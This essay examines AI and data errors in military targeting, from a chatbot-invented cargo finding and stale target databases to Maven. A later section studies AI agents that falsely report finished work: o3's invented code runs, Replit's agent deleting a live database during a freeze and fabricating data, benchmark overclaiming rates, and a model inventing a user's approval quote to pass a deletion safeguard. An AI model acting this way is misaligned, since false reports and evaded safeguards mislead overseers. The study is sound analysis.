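The analyst arguably bears some of the blame, because chatbots are known to invent findings. The analyst chose to ask one, accepted its answer without checking it and sent it out as intelligence. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* points out that companies using AI hold the person who delivers the work accountable for it. The Pentagon's principles make personnel responsible for exercising appropriate judgement over AI.

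Analysts also make this mistake without AI. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of confrontation, inspectors searched the cargo in a Saudi port and found none. That error lasted much longer than the one in 2026.

According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before. It is unclear how many of the four said so, and the accounts give no dates, numbers or details, so they don't show how common such errors are. But if the claim is true, the fault probably doesn't lie only with one careless analyst, and disciplining this one would leave the cause in place.

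The analyst's working conditions also made an error likely. Hegseth's strategy opened AI tools to the whole workforce and promised to remove bureaucratic barriers. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different orders and safety standards, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. There was no single standard for verifying what the tools produced. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported, based on a congressional watchdog's findings, that the Pentagon office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026.

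According to The Decoder, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, believes a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Shanahan also said that targeting had declined as a career field over two decades and that in 2017 it was hard to find people for the work. A command short of skilled people is more likely to give the work to a chatbot and less able to notice when the answer is wrong.

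The analyst was at fault, but so were the people who supplied the tool without a rule for checking its output. A headquarters can expect some of its analysts to be tired or rushed on any given day, so it needs procedures that work even when they are.

### Whether the late catch is reassuring

No one boarded the ship. The Maritime Executive concludes that the mistake only wasted resources, since officials caught it in time. On this view, the case is a success because people questioned a machine's finding before acting on it.

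That argument would be stronger if the check had been routine. CNN didn't report what made officials look again. Senior people are likely to examine a plan to board a Chinese ship, because it risks a clash with a nuclear power. The same false finding about a small vessel with no powerful owner might have attracted much less attention. Most intelligence reports never lead to an operation. They go into databases, where other analysts, and now agents, find them and build on them.

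The errors that become known are also a biased sample. A boarding party would have opened the containers and exposed this mistake. Nothing comparable happens to a false statement about a general's intentions or a factory's output, which may stay on file for years. The ship case shows that a late check can work, but not how many false findings get past such checks. The best way to estimate that number would be to pick released reports at random and trace their main claims back to the sources.

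Aircraft were already flying when the doubts arose. If the officials had started checking an hour or two later, or if the aircraft had been on their way to a strike instead of a boarding, the same diligence might have been useless. The last reader before an operation is also a poor choice for the only effective check, because people tend to accept a machine's output and have limited time to question it.

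### Keeping sources attached to claims

The most direct remedy is to link each factual claim to a specific passage in a source document. Reports often list their sources together, which shows what the writer consulted but not which source supports which claim. In the ship case, the claim that the cargo was nuclear components would have needed a link to a passage that said so. If no such passage existed, the link would have been missing or would have led to weaker evidence.

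The model should not write these links from memory, since it can invent a citation too. When an agent searches a database, the software that runs the search can record which documents it fetched. A program can then confirm that each cited document is in that record and that any quoted words appear in the document. The results of the legal research tools suggest that a program can't reliably confirm that the passage means what the report claims. A person has to judge that, but only for the few claims on which a decision depends, and in the case of the ship there was one such claim.

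Formatting tools need a similar restriction. A tool that converts notes into a standard report could keep statements that repeat a source separate from those that a person or a model has inferred. It could also leave the fields for source quality and confidence blank until an analyst fills them in. This would slow the analyst down at the stage where the 2026 report gained unwarranted authority.

Labeling machine-written text would also have helped, because officials would have known from the start that a chatbot was involved. But with well over a million people using GenAI.mil, most reports may soon contain some machine-written text, and readers will quickly stop noticing a general label that appears on everything. A more specific label would be more useful, such as one showing that a model made the identification and that nobody has checked it against the original. The label would have to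 stay attached when somebody copies the sentence into another document.

Secrecy limits how many readers can check a report's sources, because many aren't cleared to open a linked intercept. For them, the report could name an office that has read the original and vouches for the claim. Someone who did not write the report could also be required to read the sources before forces move based on that report alone. There is usually time for this if the report is about a cargo ship at sea, but there may not be if it is about a mobile missile launcher. The commander would then have to decide with the finding marked as unchecked.

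## Stale and mistaken data behind mistaken strikes

A mistaken strike can begin with an invented finding, like the one about the Chinese ship. It can also begin with good information that has gone out of date, been attached to the wrong building, or been misread by observers. People made all three mistakes before language models existed, and an agent that works from the same records can repeat them.

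| Error | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | A report names a cargo that no document mentions | Looking for the source |
| Stale record | A database lists a naval building that is now a school | Finding out when anybody last observed the site |
| Correct record, wrong place | Staff match the right address to the wrong building | Locating the building again by a separate method |
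| Correct observation, wrong interpretation | Observers take containers of water for explosives | Asking what else would look the same |

Stale data are records that were once correct and no longer are. They pass the provenance checks that catch fabrications, because the source exists and the words match it. Armed forces' no-strike lists, which name places they must not attack, such as hospitals, schools and embassies, can also go stale.

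### Belgrade, 1999

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring 20 embassy staff. The bombs hit the building the crew had aimed at, but the intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency about 300 metres away.

Two official accounts explain the mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (Pickering, 1999) is a senior US diplomat's presentation in Beijing, and *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (Tenet, 1999) is the CIA director's testimony to Congress.

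The CIA had the agency's correct street address, but guided bombs need coordinates. None of the three maps officers consulted showed the agency, so one officer estimated its position from street numbers. The officer took three landmarks with known addresses about a mile away, drew parallel lines from them to the agency's street, and wrongly assumed that buildings on both streets followed the same numbering. Soldiers learn this method for finding a rough position in the field, and Tenet said that nobody should use it for aerial targeting.

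People at three CIA meetings reviewed the target, but none of them asked how the officer had located it. Nothing in the file sent to the military indicated that the position was an estimate, so reviewers there assumed it was accurate.

The military then checked the location against its databases, including the no-strike list. China had moved its embassy in 1996, but all the databases still listed it at the old address, about four miles away. US officials had visited the new building, and a 1997 intelligence report gave its address, but nobody had added it to the databases. According to Pickering, the no-strike list and the target databases were not built independently, so they shared the outdated entry. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of errors will together miss only 1%, but they can miss the full 10% if the second check relies on a copy of the first one's data.

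Tenet said that agencies built these databases to catalogue targets, which do not include embassies, and that maintaining them was often the first work cut when resources were tight.

One intelligence officer nearly caught the mistake. He wasn't responsible for the target, but he remembered that the agency's headquarters was a block away, and he called the task force in Naples three days before the strike. He then left for training. When he reached Naples again, the bomber was already on its way, and the people he spoke to thought he meant that the building was a different but still legitimate target.

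China rejected this explanation and said the United States must have known where the embassy was, according to CBS News' *Envoy Fails To Soothe Beijing*. The account comes entirely from the government that dropped the bombs, but it is detailed and includes admissions of failure at several agencies.

### Kunduz, 2015

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, that belonged to the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). By MSF's count, 42 people died. MSF had given the military the hospital's coordinates, and this time the database correctly included the hospital on the no-strike list.

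General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, summarised the military's investigation that November, and US Central Command released the report the following April. The crew's target was an Afghan intelligence headquarters that the Taliban had captured. The crew had taken off in a hurry without loading the no-strike list, and the aircraft's data link then failed. They moved several miles off course because they believed someone had fired a missile at them. From there, the target's coordinates led their sensors to an open field. They searched nearby for a large building that matched the description they had heard over the radio, and chose the hospital. When the aircraft returned to its original orbit, the coordinates led to the right building, but the crew kept the hospital as their target.

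A minute before opening fire, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram. Staff there had the no-strike list but did not notice that the coordinates were on it. The firing lasted about half an hour, and MSF staff were calling the military well before it ended. MSF asked for an independent inquiry, but the US and Afghan governments never agreed to one.

The crew had a correct description but matched it to the wrong place. The check that failed required comparing one set of coordinates with a list, which ordinary software can do instantly without a language model.

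### Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber attacked the crowds at Kabul airport, US forces followed a white Toyota Corolla by drone for about eight hours and then destroyed it. They killed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

The military had intelligence that an attacker would use a white Corolla, a very common car in Kabul. Observers saw Ahmadi handle a computer bag and load containers, and interpreted both as preparations for an attack. The containers held water. That November, Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, attributed the mistaken strike to errors in carrying it out, confirmation bias and poor communication. He found no violation of the law of war.

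Bayes' rule shows why eight hours of watching did not help. After each observation,

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing this if he is a bomber ÷ chance of seeing it if he isn't).

Aid workers also carry bags and water, so the fraction was close to 1 for these observations. Repeatedly multiplying the odds by 1 does not change them, although the observers may feel surer each time.

The observers had accurately recorded what they saw, so no database could have corrected this error. Nobody had the job of arguing for an innocent explanation, and Said recommended giving that job to a separate team. The drone's video also showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch. The child was easy to miss in real time, in Said's view, but the people watching were also looking for a bomber.

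### Minab, 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. Staff had just decided to close the school, and parents were on their way to collect their children.

Counts of the dead differ. Airwars, a British group that records civilian deaths in war, identified 157 people by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. The Associated Press used this count, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026). In the first days, Iranian state media reported at least 175 dead, according to a Washington Post article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

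The United States has not formally accepted responsibility for the strike. President Trump said in June that he didn't think "it was us", according to an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer. But Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and that it was a war crime.

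The school building had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. By late 2016, a wall separated it from the rest of the compound, and it had its own entrances. A football pitch was visible in satellite images from 2017.

Bloomberg published the most detailed account of the American errors on 18 September, citing Pentagon officials with direct knowledge of an unreleased internal review, and the Ukrainian magazine Focus summarised it three days later. According to these officials, military intelligence had classified the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility for years, and nobody updated the entry. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a system not connected to the main target-planning database. The Decoder reported that staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the database.

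The images were also seven years old, according to The Decoder, which cites The New York Times. But images from 2019 would already have shown the wall, the separate entrances and the football pitch, so their age alone can't explain the mistake. Either nobody looked at them closely, or somebody saw these features and did not ask what they meant.

Two further checks failed. When the Defense Intelligence Agency's targeting data are old, officers are supposed to verify them with newer imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, according to the Times report reprinted in the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. The report adds that Iran's navy had historically not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which focused more on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea. The software for developing targets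 also displayed warnings that the intelligence was out of date and needed rechecking. Three sources told CNN that officials bypassed these warnings for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

Bloomberg's sources said the Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection teams by about 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from that team checked the site in Minab before the strike. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from 40 staff to nine during 2025 and lost its database of civilian-harm records, according to a report described by The Intercept (2026). The Pentagon's own watchdog found that the Pentagon had not fully implemented any of the required civilian-harm measures, according to The Intercept's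 *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026).

The later reports agree that the record was stale, but early reports suggested a different kind of error. One person told the Washington Post that the target list listed the building as a factory, and another said that an arms depot was nearby and that officials might have confused the two buildings. Such a mix-up would have been the same kind of mistake as in Kunduz, and a newer photograph of the school might not have prevented it.

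### Whether AI was to blame

Maven, the Pentagon's targeting and command platform, combines data from more than 150 sources. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven in the Iran campaign to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The public accounts don't establish whether the school was one of them.

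Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that Claude does not directly create targets. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans. They are probably right about where the error began, because the outdated entry was years old and could have misled even a staff working with paper files.

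It's harder to say whether AI made people less likely to catch the error. Bloomberg's sources said some Central Command staff expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. Staff who believe that will check less themselves. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike. If both accounts are true, each side was relying on the other to check the data.

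Bloomberg describes staff who trusted software too much, while CNN describes officials who ignored its warnings. Both could have happened, in different offices or with different programs. The investigation could settle this by showing which system proposed the target, what warnings it displayed and who dismissed them.

The findings are still secret. The investigating officer submitted a first version in April, and Central Command has held it since, according to a CNN report in Egypt Independent (2026). By July, commanders had not ordered the third stage of the standard damage assessment, which would help explain what happened. Cohen reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the first two stages had indicated within a week that the United States was responsible. In a published letter, the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked the Pentagon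 how analysts can report doubts about a target and why the school stayed on the list for years after the warning.

### What Central Command changed

Central Command responded partly by using more AI. It made dozens of changes to Maven with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also added more public information about civilian activity near targets and tightened the procedures for reviewing planned targets.

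These changes address the right problem. A school with a website and a painted playground leaves many public traces that software can search for across thousands of sites. But Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases. An analyst may see a flag in Maven while the old entry stays in the database, where the next user will find it. This is roughly what happened to the analyst's 2019 note.

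Letting software overwrite those databases would be risky, because a model that misreads a photograph could relabel a school as a barracks or delete a real missile site. A safer arrangement would send each flag to whoever maintains the entry, with a deadline, and show it to everyone who uses the entry until the maintainer resolves it. The public accounts don't mention such an arrangement, and they give no figures for how many stale records the new software finds or misses.

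### Maven's first years in Somalia

The Pentagon had promoted Maven as a way to make targeting more accurate long before Minab. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published by Airwars in November 2026, examines what happened after an early version arrived in Somalia in December 2017. The Intercept ran the study as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. This early version used computer vision, not a language model, to detect objects such as vehicles in drone video.

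Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007. The study compares the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) sets out the figures:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
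| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths per strike are calculated from the first two rows. If that rate had stayed at 0.39, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect the greater number of strikes, and about 19 reflect the higher rate. With so few strikes, the rise from one harmful strike in seven to one in five could also have happened by chance.

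A before-and-after comparison cannot show what would have happened without Maven, and much else changed in Somalia at the time. In 2017 the Trump administration loosened the rules that had required near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and increasingly used private contractors. The looser rules applied during all of the second period but only part of the first. Purkiss (2018) reported that the United States carried out at least 161 strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year, more than three times as many as the year before. Most of Trump's first year came before Maven.

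The military also disputes the deaths themselves. The Intercept (2020) reported that by early 2020, US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia. Airwars relies on public reports, so its count could change with the quality of local reporting.

Dividing deaths by strikes doesn't remove all these problems. Maven was meant partly to find more targets faster, so if it worked, it led to some of the additional strikes, and a rate per strike would not show the harm they added. The fairest test would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes, under the same rules, that did not. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi accepts that this makes AI's role almost impossible to establish. The study's more modest conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, is justified.

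Shabibi also describes a case in Syria that resembles the one in Kabul. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State's leader, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor told NPR that he and two friends, who both died, were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If it is true, people misidentified the occupants of a vehicle that Maven had correctly detected.

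### How an agent spreads a stale record

Staff officers and agents can both copy an old entry into a new report, but an agent does it more often because it reads and writes so much more. Suppose one target record in 500 is stale. A staff that prepares 50 targets a week will use a stale record about once every ten weeks, while a system that suggests 1,000 targets a day will use about two a day at the same error rate per target.

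A better model may not prevent mistaken strikes caused by stale data. Developers try to make models keep to their sources, but a model that always does so will also repeat a stale record. A test for hallucination would count its answer as correct because the source supports it.

The model often can't tell that a record is old. If a database search returns the words "naval facility" without a date, nothing in the model's input shows the record's age. A date can also mislead, because it may be the day somebody last edited the entry rather than the day anybody last looked at the building. When the agent puts the entry into a new target summary, the summary carries today's date, so a 2019 observation looks like a 2026 one.

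If an agent copies an incorrect entry into a target summary, a briefing and a map, another agent searching for evidence about the site will find three documents that agree and may mistake them for independent confirmation. Before the Belgrade strike, people had copied the embassy's old address into several databases by hand over three years, which agents could do in an afternoon. A program can reduce this danger by tracing each document to its original observation and counting those with the same origin as one source.

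Gaps in the data can cause similar problems. If an agent searches a no-strike list and finds no match, it may report that there are no protected sites nearby, even though it has only established that the list doesn't contain one. Reviewers drew the same conclusion from an incomplete list before the Belgrade bombing. The agent should report which list it searched and when somebody last updated the entries for that area.

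### Where an agent could help

An agent could also read fast enough to find stale records before anyone acts on them. For Minab, it could have compared the database entry with the analyst's 2019 note, newer satellite images and the school's own website, and flagged the conflict. For Belgrade, it could have found the embassy's new address in the 1997 report or the telephone directory. It would have needed access to those sources, which depends partly on connecting systems that different agencies own, because a search of only the main database would have missed records such as the 2019 note.

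A simple program can do some of this work, such as listing every target that nobody has observed for a year or every target within a set distance of a no-strike site. A language model is useful where the clues are in prose, such as an analyst's comment that a building "now appears to have a playground". How quickly information goes stale depends on the target. A bridge will probably be in the same place next year, while a mobile missile launcher may move within the hour.

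False alarms are the main difficulty in using an agent to detect stale records. Suppose that two of 1,000 targets are stale, and that the agent detects 90% of stale records but also flags 5% of good ones. It will raise about 50 false alarms, and only about one flag in 29 will be correct. Hurried staff will soon learn to dismiss the flags, and the officials CNN describes bypassed warnings that were correct. Software could make warnings harder to dismiss by blocking a flagged target until a named officer records a newer observation or accepts the risk in writing. For a fixed building like the one in Minab, getting a new photograph would usually take little effort.

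An agent can help least when observers misread what they see, because no record contradicts the mistake. The agent could list innocent reasons for a man to load containers into a car, and observers might then look for signs that distinguish an aid worker from a bomber. But somebody would still have to find out what was in the containers.

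## Reports that work was done when it was not

Staff officers send orders, check coordinates and make sure every unit has the current map. When an agent takes over such a task, it ends by reporting what it did, and that report can be false even if every record the agent read was correct. A false completion report is an agent's statement that it has carried out or verified an action when it has not.

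### What counts as a false completion report

Suppose a brigade's staff tell an agent to send a changed order to three battalions and confirm that each one has it. The agent reports that all three have received the order, but the third has not. If the agent never sent the third message, or never checked for a reply, this is a false completion report. If it sent the message and got a false delivery notice from faulty radio software, it made an honest mistake about the outcome, because its report matched the evidence it had.

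An overstated summary is partly true. For example, the agent might have logged replies from two battalions and none from a third, then reported that "the battalions have confirmed". This is deliberate deception only if the agent wrote the false sentence to make the staff believe it, and a log of its actions rarely shows whether that was the purpose.

Researchers mostly avoid the question of motive by comparing the agent's report with its work. *MCAIR* (2026) gives each task two scores. E is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it didn't, and R is 1 if its final report claims completion and 0 if it doesn't. The report is false when R is greater than E. When E is greater than R, the agent did the work without claiming it, and somebody may waste time doing it again. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower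 test, counting a claim as false only if the agent's own record contradicts it. The faulty delivery notice would count as false under the first test but not the second.

Whatever the cause, the officer who reads the report marks the third battalion as informed and plans accordingly. The fix, however, depends on the cause. Better radio software would prevent false delivery notices, but it would not help if the agent never sent the message.

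### How false reports arise

Training is probably part of the explanation. If a grader sees only the final message of a training task, it can score a convincing but false report of finished work as highly as a true one, and higher than an honest admission of failure. The usual benchmarks similarly favour a guess over "I don't know".

Smyth and colleagues offer a second possible explanation, that the training tasks were short enough that the model always did what it reported. Training would then never have separated doing the work from claiming to have done it. The difference would appear only on long or tedious tasks, where claiming takes much less effort than doing. They tested neither explanation.

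Some false reports begin when an agent does not check the result of an action. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent booking travel through a web browser. It clicked a button, did not take the snapshot that would have shown the resulting page, and reported that it could see the reservation details. It then added two flights to the user's real calendar, marked them as confirmed, and said the booking was complete.

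An agent can also lose the evidence of what it did during a long task. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness often replaces older steps with a summary. If the summary changes "message queued" to "message sent", nothing in the model's later input contradicts the error.

An agent may also base its final report on its plan instead of its results. The plan lists every action, but a single line of output may be the only sign that one failed. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users had described, one user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged despite reporting otherwise. More reasoning doesn't necessarily help. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a Chinese model, tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

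### Two early cases

In April 2025, Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues at the research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. They tested o3, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model, without giving it any tools, so it could not run code. It still often claimed that it had. In one conversation, it gave the user a large number and said it had tested the number with a program and found it to be prime. When the user pointed out that the number was divisible by 3, o3 blamed a copying error and still claimed to have run the program.

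Transluce found false claims of completed work more often in OpenAI's reasoning models than in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. It suggested lost context as one possible cause. OpenAI's software removed the model's earlier reasoning between messages, so o3 had no record to consult when a user asked how it had reached an answer. The test was somewhat artificial because o3 lacked the code tool it normally had in ChatGPT. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful, and responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure.

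The second case involved Replit's agent, which builds and runs software. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor, was using it to build an application and had ordered a freeze on all changes. The agent deleted his live database anyway. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that, by Lemkin's account, the agent then fabricated reports and user data and told him that recovery was impossible. *Oopsie Replit AI deletes massive amounts of code and data*, from the newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs, reports that the agent deleted the records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies and invented about 4,000 user accounts.

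Lemkin restored the data by hand. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that he thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. A user who trusted the agent's answer would have given up on data that still existed. The AI-written summary in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a register of AI incidents, still lists the loss as permanent.

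Headlines called the episode a cover-up, partly because the agent later wrote that it had "panicked", as Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports. That statement is poor evidence of motive, because models can also invent explanations and Lemkin had been pressing the agent for one. Most of the public details come from Lemkin's own posts.

Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, improving its recovery system and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. These changes limit the damage an agent can do, but they don't make its reports more accurate.

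### Rates measured in 2026

Smyth and colleagues built the most direct test, OverclaimBench. They gave agents folders of files to review, such as a software team's backlog, a set of mathematical proofs or the code of a billing service, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. The researchers did not break any tools or put the agents under pressure, and all the files fitted within each model's input limit. Twelve models made 1,140 attempts in total. The researchers checked the log to see which files each agent had read, and counted a file as covered if the agent had seen at least one line unique to it.

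Even by that lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs the agent explicitly claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Individual models behaved quite differently, as these results from 100 runs each show:

| Model | Covered every file | Admitted a gap | Left the gap out | Falsely claimed full coverage |
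|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

Across all twelve models, agents falsely claimed to have covered every file in 409 runs, and they covered every file in only 366. A claim of full coverage was therefore more likely to be false than true, even if every agent that covered all the files said so.

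The false claims also hid defects that the researchers had planted in the files. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58% of these defects, while agents that had covered every file missed 32%. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

More runs covered every file when the researchers required a lead agent to delegate to subagents. But depending on the model, the agents did not disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete. A lead agent may have only its subagents' reports to go on, just as a headquarters may have only reports from its units in the field.

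These figures overstate the danger for ordinary tasks. The researchers chose large, tangled sets of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. The tests most closely resemble intelligence staff work in which an agent has to read a long list of reports and certify that it has read them all.

Advani's rates come from simulated customer service, where a program checks whether the agent changed the company's records correctly. Agents failed 1,730 of 9,876 tasks, and in 616 of those failures they told the customer the job was done. That is 36% of failures and 6% of all tasks. The share of failures reported as done ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

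Newer models appear to claim less often that they did work they had not done, according to developers' own figures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a task needs a web search but the search tool is broken. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the broken tool in 77.8% of its final messages, and GPT-6 Astra in 1.6%. In coding tasks that OpenAI selected to provoke dishonest reports, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra.

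Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives much lower rates. An automated classifier looked for training episodes in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done. It flagged 0.18% of episodes for Mythos 5.1 and 0.59% for the older Claude Opus 4.6, in environments shared by both models.

Anthropic's 0.18% and OverclaimBench's 80% are compatible because they were calculated differently. Anthropic divided by all episodes, including those in which the model did the work, and set the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases. Smyth and colleagues divided by the runs in which the agent had already fallen short. A headquarters would need both numbers. Anthropic's rate helps predict how many false reports will arrive, and OverclaimBench's helps determine how far to trust a report on a task the agent might not have finished. Even at the lower rate, if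 each of the 100,000 agents that the Pentagon's workforce had built by April completed one task a day, they would produce 180 false reports a day.

Anthropic also found two rare cases that would worry a commander when it monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1. In one, a safeguard required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and the model made up a quotation from the user. In the other, the model was supposed to count consecutive alerts that no human had answered, but it reported a message of praise from a user whose name it had invented and reset the counter.

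### How often people do it

Armies dealt with false reports long before they used language-model agents. Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, held discussion groups with officers across the Army. In *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), they concluded that untruthfulness was surprisingly common and that the Army encouraged and sanctioned much of it.

They identified overload as the cause. Wong had calculated in 2002 that an Army company's mandatory training would take 297 days a year, when only 256 were available. Commanders still had to report on all of it. In *Army's paradox*, Charles Allen, a colleague at the War College, summarises their finding as too many requirements driving officers to falsify reports. Officers learned to sign the reports anyway and became "ethically numb", a phrase from the study quoted in War on the Rocks' *Lying to Ourselves*.

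Discussion groups can show that a practice is familiar, but not how often it happens, so the study provides no rate to compare with the agents'. Many of its examples are also minor, such as adjusting a sergeant's weight on an evaluation. In the closing part, republished as *Lying to Ourselves, Part Three*, the two professors acknowledge that the habit may be as old as large bureaucracies.

People also send wrong reports about combat, often in good faith. NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia produced three very different counts of the army vehicles and guns it had hit in Kosovo. General Henry Shelton, the senior US officer, gave the first as the bombing ended in June. NATO gave the second in September, after a team had searched the ground and compared its findings with cockpit video, satellite images and pilots' accounts. Barry and Thomas's *The Kosovo Cover-Up* gave the third in Newsweek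 in May 2000, attributing it to an unreleased US Air Force report on what investigators had found on the ground.

| Count | Tanks | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelton, June 1999 | About 120 | About 220 | Up to 450 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

The Pentagon stood by the September figures. Yugoslav forces had time to tow damaged vehicles away, so a count of wrecks is only a minimum. NATO was also counting successful strikes, which can damage a vehicle without destroying it. But a pilot at high altitude could easily mistake a decoy for a tank, or hit the same wreck twice. The true number probably lies between the last two counts, but nobody has established where.

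### Whether agents would make it worse

An agent has no promotion to lose by reporting bad news. It can take the number of working vehicles straight from the maintenance system every morning, which a tired lieutenant may not do. If agents made honest reporting easy enough, they would remove some of the overload that Wong and Gerras blamed for false reports. Agents also leave a log, whereas an officer who falsely reports a vehicle inspection usually leaves no trace.

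However, an agent can't attend training or inspect a vehicle. A company required to complete 297 days of training will still have only 256 days available, and an agent can falsely certify the missing 41 days faster than any officer could. Headquarters may also ask for more reports once they take so little effort to write.

People who falsify reports usually know which ones are false. The officers in the study mostly described bending the truth about requirements they considered pointless, and many of them would presumably never lie about the position of friendly troops. Agents don't seem to reliably limit their false reports to unimportant work. In OverclaimBench, they falsely claimed full coverage in security audits and in checks on whether payment software was safe to release.

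Agents will probably reduce false reporting where an action leaves a computer record and somebody compares the report with that record. They could well increase false reporting where the report depends on something a person did or saw, because they make unsupported statements easier to produce. A fair test would give human staffs and agents the same reporting tasks and deadlines, and check both sets of reports against the records.

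### A boundary change that never left the queue

In a hypothetical case, two battalions are fighting side by side. Each can normally fire artillery inside its own area without asking the other, but must coordinate before firing across the boundary between them. At 14:00 the brigade moves the boundary south, which transfers a wooded strip from 2nd Battalion to 1st Battalion. An agent must tell both battalions and confirm that they have acknowledged the change.

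First Battalion acknowledges the new boundary. The link to 2nd Battalion is down, so its message stays in the outgoing queue, and the software returns "accepted", which means only that it has stored the message. At 14:20 the agent reports that both battalions have acknowledged. The brigade's operations officer clears 1st Battalion to move, and by 15:30 one of its companies is in the wood. Second Battalion still has the old boundary on its map, so when it sees movement in what it believes is its own area, it plans artillery fire on the wood without asking anybody.

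Each person in this chain acted sensibly on the information available. The error could have stopped at 14:20 if the brigade's software had ignored the agent's sentence and waited for a signal from 2nd Battalion's own system. Such signals differ in how much they prove:

| Signal | What it establishes | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
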